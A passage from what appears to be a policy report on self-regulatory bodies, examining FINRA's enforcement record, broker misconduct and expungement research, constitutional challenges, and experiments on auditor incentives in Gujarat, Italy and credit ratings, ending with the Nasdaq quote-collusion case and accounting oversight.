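FINRA learns of possible misconduct from its regular examinations of firms, computer searches of trading data and investors' complaints. In 2025, it conducted 970 routine examinations, about three for every ten member firms, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. It also referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. FINRA can punish only its members and the people who work for them, so it has to refer cases against anyone else.

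Investigators can demand documents and testimony from a member firm. If they find a problem, they may settle it informally, for example with a "cautionary action letter". More serious cases go to the enforcement department, which tells the firm what charges it is considering and normally gives it 30 days to respond. The firm can then accept a penalty and give up its right to a hearing, or contest the charges.

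*Black v. SEC* (US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, 2026) describes the stages of a contested FINRA case. A three-member FINRA panel hears the evidence and decides on a penalty. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has members from inside and outside the industry, and the penalty usually doesn't take effect until the council decides. FINRA must report any final penalty to the SEC, which can review it at the firm's request or on its own initiative and then confirm, change or cancel it. The firm can then appeal to a federal appeals court.

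The SEC's review can overturn FINRA's penalties, but it can take years. In 2015 FINRA brought charges against Frank Black and the brokerage firm he owned. The panel fined them $243,000 in total and barred Black for life. The council cut the fines to $146,000 and kept the bar. Black appealed to the SEC in May 2019 and waited until December 2023 for a decision, while the bar stayed in force. The SEC then set aside the bar and half of the remaining fines, partly because FINRA had handed over some of its notes too late. FINRA later dropped that part of the case.

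### How much FINRA punishes

The figures for 2020 to 2024 below come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, and those for 2025 from its annual report.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
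| Fines and surrendered profits, $ million | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 | 77.6 (fines only) |
| Restitution ordered, $ million | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |

FINRA suspended fewer people in 2025 than in any of the previous five years. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22 per cent from 552 the year before (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). By the same count, fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, but they would have fallen without a single fine of $26 million. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports that the number of fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to 10, and describes a steady fall in cases over the past decade.

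Fewer cases could mean that brokers are behaving better, that FINRA is investigating less, or that it is settling more matters informally. FINRA warns that its count of formal actions leaves out the many investigations it resolves informally or closes without action. The yearly totals are therefore a poor measure of misconduct, and the records of individual brokers are more useful.

### What happens to advisers after misconduct

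Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used BrokerCheck to compile the career records of about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. They call them all financial advisers, although many are stockbrokers. FINRA sorts the entries on an adviser's record into 23 categories, some of which, such as personal bankruptcy, don't imply wrongdoing. Egan and colleagues counted only six as misconduct, covering customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award to the customer, final regulatory, criminal or civil actions against the adviser, and departures from a firm after allegations.

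By this measure, 7.28 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and about 0.6 per cent got a new entry each year. The median settlement was $40,000 and the average about $550,000. A settlement does not prove that the adviser did anything wrong, since a firm may pay to get rid of a weak complaint. But 27 per cent of the currently registered advisers with a record had more than one entry. If these entries were mostly bad luck, only about 2 per cent of advisers with one entry would have gone on to get another.

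Advisers with a misconduct record were five times as likely as the average adviser to get a new entry in a given year. The comparison holds among colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so it doesn't simply reflect differences between firms or places. Misconduct is much more concentrated among financial advisers than malpractice claims are among American doctors. Doctors face claims at a roughly similar yearly rate, but more than half face one eventually.

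About half of the advisers with new misconduct had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers. But 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. Of every 100 advisers with new misconduct, then, about 50 stayed at their firm, 22 moved to another and 28 were out of the industry, at least for a while. A broker who leaves the industry may still be able to sell insurance under a state licence.

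The firms that hired these advisers tended to pay less and already employed more people with misconduct records. They were also less likely to dismiss an adviser for new misconduct. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co., Wells Fargo Advisors Financial Network and First Allied Securities had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Advisers were more than twice as likely to commit misconduct if their firm's executives and officers had misconduct records.

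Since the records are public, customers could avoid these firms. Egan and colleagues think that many customers don't know the records exist or can't interpret them, and that some firms in effect specialise in serving these customers. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary investors, and in counties with older and less educated populations. In many counties in Florida and California, roughly one adviser in five had a record. This pattern fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because older people may also have more savings to lose and more time to complain. The journal version by Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) reports the same main results.

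These findings suggest that a shared reputation does not always make firms police each other. A careful firm suffers when the public distrusts all brokers, but it can use its own clean record to attract customers who check brokers' records. It therefore has less reason to press FINRA to drive out the worst advisers than a nuclear utility has to press INPO to fix the worst plants.

FINRA leaves most of this discipline to employers. If 0.6 per cent of today's 630,000 registered people acquire a misconduct entry each year, that is about 3,800 people, 20 times the number FINRA barred in 2025. Most of these entries probably would not justify a lifetime bar, and the 0.6 per cent rate comes from an earlier period. But the employers who care least about misconduct can undo much of the discipline that stricter employers impose, and only a regulator can stop them.

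### Erased complaints

A broker can ask an arbitrator to remove a complaint from the database, a process known as expungement. It exists because FINRA publishes many unverified allegations, some of which are false. Once an arbitrator approves a request and the entry is removed, neither regulators nor customers can see it. Brokers cannot use expungement to remove criminal, civil or regulatory findings.

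Honigsberg and Jacob (2020), in *Deleting misconduct*, found 6,660 requests to remove allegations from brokers' records between 2007 and 2016, equal to about 12 per cent of the allegations made by customers and firms. Arbitrators granted 84 per cent of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers who had allegations removed were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. If arbitrators had removed only false complaints, these brokers should have behaved about as well afterwards as anybody else.

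Honigsberg and Jacob also tested whether erasing a complaint makes a broker behave worse. Simply comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants would be misleading, because arbitrators may reject the worst cases. The researchers therefore relied on the randomness in how FINRA chooses arbitrators. An algorithm draws up a random list of candidates, and each side strikes out names it dislikes and ranks the rest. Some brokers happen to get more lenient lists than others, which affects their chance of success but should not otherwise affect their later conduct.

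In borderline cases, where a different arbitrator might have decided differently, brokers who won an expungement later had 0.31 more years with new allegations, including ones they later had erased, than brokers who lost. Much of this increase came from further successful expungements. The winners were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm. One likely reason for the worse conduct is that FINRA punishes repeat offenders more heavily, so a broker with an erased offence risks a smaller penalty for the next one. The result applies only to borderline cases and is weak evidence about obviously false complaints.

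Expungements granted through FINRA arbitration rose from 59 in 2015 to 545 in 2018, according to a count by PIABA, the association of investors' lawyers, cited in Welsch (2021), *Investor Complaints Are Being Erased From Advisor Records*. FINRA responded by asking the SEC to approve a special roster of arbitrators with extra training. Investment Advisor (2022) reported that FINRA was also considering moving these decisions from arbitrators to itself and state regulators. It kept arbitration, but under rules that took effect in October 2023, most requests need the unanimous agreement of three arbitrators chosen at random from the roster. Random selection prevents brokers from rejecting arbitrators they expect to be strict. Honigsberg and Jacob's data end too early to show whether the new rules work.

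### Whether large firms get gentler treatment

Owners of small brokerage firms have long complained that FINRA picks on them because they cannot afford to fight back. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm CSG Law that seems to support them. In 2025 FINRA filed 103 formal actions against small firms, 27 per cent more than in 2024, while its actions against large firms fell by more than 30 per cent. CSG Law also calculated that actions against small firms had risen by more than 90 per cent since 2020. FINRA disputed this, saying the increase was much smaller.

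Even if the law firm's figures are right, they are weak evidence of favouritism. A formal action against a large firm may cover far more misconduct than one against a small firm, so the number of actions doesn't show how severely FINRA treats each group. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA snapshot shows concentration in largest firms, coastal states*, 149 large firms employed about 82 per cent of registered people at the end of 2024. At the average rate Egan and colleagues found, a firm with 3,500 advisers would have about 21 with new misconduct each year, and a firm with ten would have one about every 17 years.

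Misconduct occurs at large firms as well as small ones, and more than 15 per cent of advisers at some of the largest had a record of it. Tuch (2015), in *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers*, examined every FINRA disciplinary matter from 2008 to mid-2013 and found that FINRA had sanctioned very few investment bankers. Investment bankers advise companies on mergers and on selling shares, and many of them work for the largest firms. FINRA may have been reluctant to pursue them, but their clients also have less need to complain to FINRA, because they are mostly companies with their own lawyers and can sue or hire another bank.

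Until 2022, FINRA's guidelines recommended fines of no more than $310,000 for many violations by midsize and large firms, a trivial sum for a company with billions in revenue. FINRA often went higher, as with its record $70 million fine against the trading app Robinhood. According to InvestmentNews' *Finra sanctions reform means larger firms could see tougher penalties* (2022), removing the ceiling brought the guidelines into line with what FINRA already did.

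A better test would compare penalties for similar offences. Gadinis (2012), in *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers*, did this for the SEC's own cases in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. The SEC took action only against the firm, rather than its employees, in 40 per cent of cases involving big firms and 10 per cent of those involving smaller firms. Big firms and their employees were also more likely than their smaller counterparts to face an administrative proceeding instead of a court case, and courts are more likely to ban defendants from the industry. Within administrative proceedings, big firms and their employees were less likely to be banned for the same violation and comparable harm to investors.

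Firms do not fund the SEC through membership dues, so dues cannot explain this pattern. Some of it may be innocent, because blame is harder to assign in a company with thousands of employees than in one where the owner also deals with customers. Gadinis finds the gentler treatment of individual employees harder to justify, and mentions the concern that SEC officials may go easy on firms that could later hire them. Whatever the cause, a similar gap in FINRA's cases would be weak evidence that large funders buy leniency, while a gap much wider than the SEC's would be far stronger evidence.

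### Why nobody knows what would happen without FINRA

The amount of recorded misconduct depends on how hard people look for it. If FINRA doubled its number of examiners, it would probably find more violations at first, even if the extra examinations also deterred some brokers from cheating. A regulator that did nothing would record no violations, so a low count does not by itself show that a regulator is effective.

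The studies of advisers can't solve this problem because everyone in them was registered with FINRA. The SEC or the states regulate investment advisers, who appear in Egan and colleagues' data only if they were also registered as brokers. A comparison with the years before the NASD began in 1939 wouldn't solve it either, because markets and securities law have changed too much since then.

Researchers can still measure the effect of particular rules. Because the lists of arbitrators were random, researchers could show that one FINRA procedure probably increased misconduct. FINRA's decision to examine some lower-risk firms less often could allow a similar test. If FINRA released its risk scores, researchers could compare firms that only just qualified for the longer interval with firms that only just missed it. A higher rate of complaints at the firms examined less often would suggest that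 the more frequent examinations had been preventing misconduct. This would measure only the value of some examinations at relatively safe firms. FINRA as a whole might be worth much more or much less.

### Whether a private body may hold this power

FINRA's critics also argue that, however well FINRA does its job, the Constitution does not allow a private corporation to punish people under federal law. The most important test of this argument so far involves Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City. In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine of charging customers unreasonable fees and misusing their assets, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. A FINRA panel ruled against the firm in March 2022, imposed a permanent bar, ordered more than $2.3 million in restitution and told Alpine to stop these practices.

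Alpine appealed within FINRA, and in October 2022 it also sued. While the appeal was under way, FINRA concluded that Alpine had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and had taken over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions. In April 2023 FINRA began proceedings to expel the firm, using an expedited process that Tierney (2024) distinguishes from ordinary disciplinary cases.

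Alpine argues that FINRA could not lawfully expel it whether FINRA is private or part of the government, according to a summary in Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation. If FINRA is private, the argument goes, it is using government power without enough government supervision. If it is part of the government, its leaders hold office illegally, because the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, or someone Congress has authorised, to appoint officials with significant power.

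In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted a small part of this argument, ruling that FINRA could not expel Alpine through the expedited process before the SEC could review the decision. An expelled firm has to close its securities business, and a later victory at the SEC cannot bring the business back. The court did not decide whether FINRA's leaders need government appointments. Judge Justin Walker would have gone further. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* quotes his objection that, until the SEC accepts an appeal, "FINRA wields its enforcement powers unilaterally".

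FINRA changed its rules so that an expedited expulsion takes effect only after SEC review. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and the case returned to a lower court. In April 2026, Judge Beryl Howell rejected seven of Alpine's eight claims, found that the court had no jurisdiction over the eighth, and dismissed the case. Howell held that FINRA is a private body and that the SEC supervises it sufficiently, because FINRA "is subordinate to the SEC" at every stage.

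The 2024 ruling helps firms more than individuals. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* explains the appeals court's reasoning that a person barred by FINRA can do other work while appealing to the SEC. For somebody like Black, who had worked in the securities industry since 1971, four and a half years of other work is more than a minor inconvenience. Black has also challenged FINRA's structure. In March 2026 the district court in North Carolina dismissed that case because the question is now for a federal appeals court to decide, which it has not yet done.

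The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets, has supported another challenge, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Its lawyer Zac Morgan summarises the argument in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026), an article against copying FINRA for AI. He contends that FINRA enforces federal law without a single properly appointed officer, and that SEC review cannot fix this. So far courts have disagreed, but mostly because the SEC can overrule FINRA. A private regulator with similar powers and weaker supervision would probably face more legal trouble.

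### Abolition and reform

Some critics want to abolish FINRA. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy recalls an argument the newspaper published a year earlier that self-regulatory bodies are an "administrative state inside the administrative state" and use powers that belong to government. He replies that a private body can supply expertise as long as government has the final say.

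Abolishing FINRA would make one government agency clearly responsible, but that agency would have to take over FINRA's work. FINRA had about 3,700 employees at the end of 2025 and tracks an average of 885 billion market events a day. Congress would need to fund a similar operation or charge the industry for it. Gadinis's findings also suggest that a government agency might treat large firms just as gently.

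FINRA defends itself on similar grounds, saying that it costs taxpayers nothing, draws on its members' knowledge of the business and has technology that no single firm could provide. It also points to its supervision by the SEC and Congress. These are reasonable arguments for having a body like FINRA, but they don't show that FINRA punishes the right people or enough of them.

In 2025 FINRA began a programme of changes called FINRA Forward, many of which reduce the burden on the firms it regulates. FINRA now tells firms roughly when to expect a routine examination, asks them for less data and has expanded a scheme that lets them fix some problems informally. A firm under investigation can meet the enforcement staff at the start, receives an update at least every 90 days and hears the main findings before the staff propose charges. Over the same year, FINRA's workforce shrank by about 500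 people, or 12 per cent.

FINRA also hired two outsiders to review its enforcement work, the law professor Paul Eckert and the former SEC commissioner Troy Paredes. In *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*, Eckert and Paredes (2026) advise FINRA to rely less on case numbers to measure success and to consider alternatives to formal action when these would fix problems and compensate investors faster. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, welcomed the report and promised a public enforcement manual. He also plans to take a more direct part in enforcement decisions, as the report proposes. This could make decisions more consistent, but it also gives more influence over them to a chief executive who answers to a board on which the industry holds nearly half the seats.

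Eckert and Paredes held dozens of meetings, including with member firms, investor advocates and state regulators. But they did not audit FINRA or analyse its past cases, and they took no position on whether it should bring more or fewer cases. Their report is therefore useful for understanding how FINRA treats the firms it accuses, but much less useful for judging how well it protects investors.

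Fairer procedures are valuable in themselves, as Black's case shows, and informal fixes may well help customers sooner than a long dispute would. Both changes also suit FINRA's members and come while the Trump administration is loosening regulation generally, as one would expect if FINRA enforces its rules mainly to keep the government from stepping in. But the number of cases had been falling for years before 2025, under presidents of both parties, so the current administration cannot be the whole explanation.

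## Experiments on whether inspectors favour those who pay them

Gadinis's findings about the SEC suggest that a regulator can go easier on big firms without depending on their dues. To isolate the effect of payment, researchers have to change who pays an inspector and keep everything else the same. Nobody has done this with INPO, Responsible Care or FINRA. The closest evidence comes from pollution auditors in India and credit-rating agencies in the United States.

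In both those cases, the inspected company paid the inspector directly. Members of a self-regulatory body instead pay dues into a common fund, from which the body pays its inspectors, so findings about direct payment apply only partly to such bodies.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. As safeguards, the court that created the system barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the board to withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

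Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

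Working with the board, the four economists ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and required the other 233, chosen at random, to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked by lottery. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

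Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old system. The table compares these back-checks with what the auditors had reported, using figures calculated from the economists' estimates.

| Pollution readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
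| **False reports of compliance (the difference)** | **28.8 points** | **5.4 points** |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports. Under the old system, auditors seem to have made up numbers that would not attract attention. They reported airborne particle levels between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit at 73 per cent of plants. The back-checks found levels in that range at only 19 per cent of plants, and levels above the limit at 59 per cent.

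In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the result is not explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system. The main results also held after a correction for plants that submitted no audit, which were about 30 per cent of the total in a given year and a similar share of both groups.

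Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system, with nearly all of the improvement in water pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

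The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions and many remained above the limit. These plants also had the most to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity over 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for readings less than one and a half times the limit. Honest inspection seems to have changed behaviour mainly where a public regulator was likely to act on it, so a self-regulatory body with truthful inspectors may still need the support of a strong public regulator.

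### Which of the changes mattered

The Gujarat experiment shows that auditors lied under one set of arrangements and mostly stopped under another. It cannot show how much of the improvement came from pooling the payments, because the economists introduced the lottery, the central pool, the higher fee and the back-checks together. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Pooling the money, for instance, would not stop lenient auditors from winning work if factories could still choose their auditors. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and go on inventing readings.

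Only the accuracy bonus started at a different time. When it began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the plants under the new system, with no similar rise at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because the economists did not assign the bonus to auditors at random. The bonus also cannot explain all of the improvement, since auditors were already reporting more honestly in the first year.

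The Gujarat pool also differed from a self-regulatory body's funds in that the researchers had raised the money themselves, so the plants under the new system paid nothing for their audits. Even a separate estimate of the pool's effect would therefore have shown the effect of payment by outsiders rather than collective payment by an industry.

A later study from Italy, Vannutelli's *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (2022), comes closer to separating the choice of inspector from the pay. Italian towns must have professional auditors check their budgets. The auditors serve three-year terms and also advise on the budget. Until a reform in 2011, the mayor's majority on the town council chose them. Since then, a local office of the interior ministry has drawn names by lottery, but towns still set the auditor's pay within narrow national limits. Vannutelli followed 5,603 towns from 2007 to 2015. Each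 town switched to the lottery when its auditor's term ended, on a date unrelated to the reform, so Vannutelli could compare towns that switched early with towns that had yet to switch.

After switching, towns spent 9 per cent more on repaying debt and increased their budget surpluses by 8 per cent. They did this mainly by collecting over 20 per cent more property tax, apparently from owners whom mayors had previously left alone. The effects were larger where auditors had been most at risk of capture.

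Choosing auditors by lottery therefore seems to help even when the rules on pay stay the same. But the reform also changed who the auditors were and almost ended reappointments, cutting the share of auditors who served a second term from 57 per cent to 1 per cent. New entrants made up about 60 per cent of the auditors on the list, but they cannot account for the whole effect, because larger towns also improved and the law allowed those towns only auditors who had done the job before. The end of reappointment may have mattered more. Towns improved most when the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed, which suggests that auditors had been lenient with mayors who might rehire them.

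The Italian study measures the health of town budgets rather than the honesty of audits, so its results are not directly comparable with Gujarat's. Vannutelli found larger gains where auditors had more expertise, and suggests that there may be a trade-off between bias and information, because an auditor the mayor did not choose may be less biased but know less about the town. INPO favours information by borrowing inspectors from other utilities. In 2019 Italy's large towns won back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

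An inspector may also favour an employer without being paid a bonus. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and others paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Frontline's *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts*, those who believed they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous. Some may have hoped for more work from the side they thought had hired them, so the experiment does not rule out a financial motive. But it suggests that a fixed salary is not enough to make inspectors neutral if they see themselves as working for the industry.

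### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Companies want better grades because they can then borrow at lower interest rates. Investors used to pay the agencies for these grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

For four years, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings and S&P did not. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the economy or in the kinds of companies borrowing cannot easily explain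 this, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings.

On average, ratings rose by about a fifth of a category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees, or whose issuers were weaker and had more to gain from a better grade. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because if S&P had changed its methods in 1974 for some unrelated reason, it is hard to see why the change would have helped only those bonds.

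The study doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying, since some investors, such as those betting that a company will fail, would welcome a low rating. Research described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) found preliminary evidence that ratings lean towards the position of an investor who pays for them, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who scrutinise the result. Changing who pays may therefore change the direction of the bias without removing it.

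Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. If self-regulatory bodies respond to money in the same way, they should be most lenient towards their largest funders.

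### What pooled dues change

Suppose an audit firm has 20 clients that pay equal fees. If it fails one of them, that client can hire a more lenient auditor, and the firm loses 5 per cent of its income. Suppose instead that 20 companies pool equal dues to fund a self-regulatory body. An inspector who fails one of them earns the same salary as before, and the company cannot switch to another inspector. But if the company can leave the body, its departure would still cut the body's income by 5 per cent, or by 40 per cent if it had been paying 40 per cent of the dues.

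Pooling therefore moves the pressure from the inspector to the people who run the body. They can respond in ways that back-checks like Gujarat's would miss, such as hiring fewer inspectors, visiting less often or writing weaker rules. In Gujarat the government set the pollution limits, so auditors only had to report readings honestly. INPO and the ACC write their own standards, and an honest inspector can only report whether a company meets them.

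A large funder can apply more pressure if it would lose less by leaving, so a chemical company's threat to leave is more credible than a broker's or a nuclear utility's. Funders of some other self-regulatory bodies have withdrawn their money. Responsible Care's certification also has a conflict of interest, because members usually hire and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of AI developers, reports that auditors in other fields usually consider a client too important when it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. INPO's average member would be well below that benchmark, and so would even a very large broker at FINRA. If three AI developers funded a body equally, each would supply 33 per cent. It would take at least seven equal members to bring each below 15 per cent, and eleven to bring each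 below 10. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that an audit firm could stay under the limit more easily if it also worked for other kinds of AI company, and a self-regulatory body could likewise admit smaller developers. The benchmark is probably too strict for a body whose members cannot leave, and it may be too lenient for one whose largest members also control the board.

Researchers could use mergers to test directly whether large funders get gentler treatment. When one nuclear company buys another's reactors, its share of INPO's dues presumably rises, although the reactors are the same. Researchers could check whether INPO's ratings of those reactors then improved by more than the NRC's published inspection results did. The NRC's results would serve as the benchmark, as Moody's ratings did in the credit-rating study, and would help to separate favouritism from real improvement under a better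 owner. INPO would first have to release its old ratings.

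## What official inquiries found when self-regulation failed

Pressure on the people who run a self-regulatory body is hard to study by experiment, but official investigators can sometimes find evidence of it because they can demand internal documents and question staff. They have investigated failures in share trading, accounting, nuclear power and oil. In some cases, powerful members had weakened the oversight they were paying for. In others, the self-regulatory body missed a serious problem although nobody seems to have pressed it to ignore the problem.

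### How dealers kept prices apart on Nasdaq

In the early 1990s the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Nearly every trade there involved a market maker, a firm that offers to buy a company's shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one. The gap between the best buying and selling prices is a cost to investors and income for market makers.

Nasdaq share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In a 1996 report, the SEC found that market makers had an unwritten rule against quoting many shares in odd eighths, such as $20 1/8 or $20 3/8. The gap between the buying and selling prices of those shares therefore almost never fell below a quarter of a dollar. Where competition would have cut the gap to an eighth, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and later sold them lost an extra $125. The rule covered about 78 per cent of the American shares on Nasdaq's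 main list that cost more than $10.

Market makers enforced the rule themselves. A trader who offered a better price could expect competitors to call and complain, and some might refuse to trade with them. One trader who had made such calls described "peer pressure" and said no trader wants to look like a fool. INPO also relies on peer pressure, but nuclear executives want their peers to run safe plants because an accident at any plant would hurt them all. Nasdaq's market makers all gained from wide gaps, so peer pressure among them worked against the public.

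The rule did not reflect the cost of trading. The same firms also traded anonymously on Instinet, a private system where their quotes did not affect what the public paid. There they quoted the same shares in odd and even eighths almost equally often, and about 85 per cent of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq.

The NASD had known about the rule for years. In June 1990 members of its trading committee discussed the rule, which one called an "ethic", and the phone calls used to enforce it. They decided to leave the matter to a trade association. Two years later a senior executive described the pressure on traders in a memo to top management and recommended protecting those who offered better prices, but the NASD did not investigate. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, produced evidence that market makers might be colluding. The NASD publicly denied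 collusion and sponsored research to discredit the two economists. Under its agreement with one outside economist, the NASD could pay $1,000 to block publication of unwelcome results.

Meanwhile, the NASD was strict with a group of firms that market makers disliked. These firms traded heavily through an automatic system for small orders, which made market makers trade at their quoted prices. The NASD listed a special telephone number for reporting violations on this system, sent examiners on sweeps of the firms and held up membership applications from similar firms. When the firms filed several thousand complaints that market makers were refusing to honour their quotes, an NASD committee threw out most of them under criteria that conflicted with the NASD's own rule. One would expect this if large firms were using the rules to raise rivals' costs. The SEC did not judge whether individual cases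 against the small-order firms were justified, so some of them may have been.

The SEC also counted the NASD's formal actions against members that belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the industry's largest firms.

| Reason for the action | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to trade at a quoted price | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Quoting too wide a gap | 4 | 17 | 19 | 65 | 44 |
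| Reporting trades late or wrongly | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

The SEC opened its investigation in the autumn of 1994, and the figures in the first and third rows rose sharply the next year. This fits the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, in which a self-regulatory body enforces its rules just strictly enough to keep the government from stepping in. The complaints from small-order firms might explain the rise in the first row, but not in the third. Late reporting was already a problem. In 1994, market makers reported at least 3.6 per cent of Nasdaq trades late, compared with 0.09 per cent on the New York Stock Exchange, which also regulated itself.

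Enforcement actions over wide gaps between buying and selling prices had risen earlier, as public criticism grew. The rule being enforced may have done more harm than good. It limited each market maker's gap to 125 per cent of the average of the three narrowest gaps for the same share, so a firm that narrowed its own gap could force its competitors to narrow theirs. This gave market makers another reason to discourage each other from narrowing their gaps.

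The SEC attributed the market makers' influence to the board and committee seats they held rather than the dues they paid. Their representatives held a majority on Nasdaq's board and on the NASD's most important committees. NASD staff needed permission from a committee of members to bring a disciplinary case, and district committees also judged the cases they approved. Staff also came to see members as customers. Managers asked firms to rate individual examiners, and one executive praised a disciplinary case as good service to "our market maker customers".

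The SEC censured the NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. A committee led by former senator Warren Rudman had already recommended separating the market from its regulator. In 1996 the NASD set up a subsidiary to handle regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nasdaq's Pursuit of Exchange Status and an Initial Public Offering*. It also gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board, and FINRA's by-laws still give public governors a majority. Members' committees lost their veto over disciplinary cases. Industry members kept a majority on each hearing panel, but a professional hearing officer now led it. The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and more staff.

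The SEC had supervised the NASD throughout, and it accepted some responsibility. Its staff had described similar practices as early as 1963, including wide gaps between buying and selling prices set by committees of members. The investigation followed an academic study, lawsuits and newspaper stories. As with pollution from chemical plants, outsiders could find the problem because the figures were public.

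### The accounting firms that refused to pay

American accounting firms pressured their overseer more directly, through its budget. In 1977 their professional institute created the Public Oversight Board to oversee a programme in which firms that audited public companies reviewed each other's work. These firms funded the board through their dues. The board said it was independent because it chose its own members and set its own budget.

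In 2000 the SEC wanted the Public Oversight Board to investigate whether accounting firms were sufficiently independent of the companies they audited. That May, the firms' membership section refused to pay for the investigation. The SEC stepped in, and in June it and the five largest firms agreed that the reviews would go ahead. The board then received a new charter. According to the board's last annual report (Public Oversight Board, 2002), the charter initially capped the board's funding at $5.2 million, with more available if necessary.

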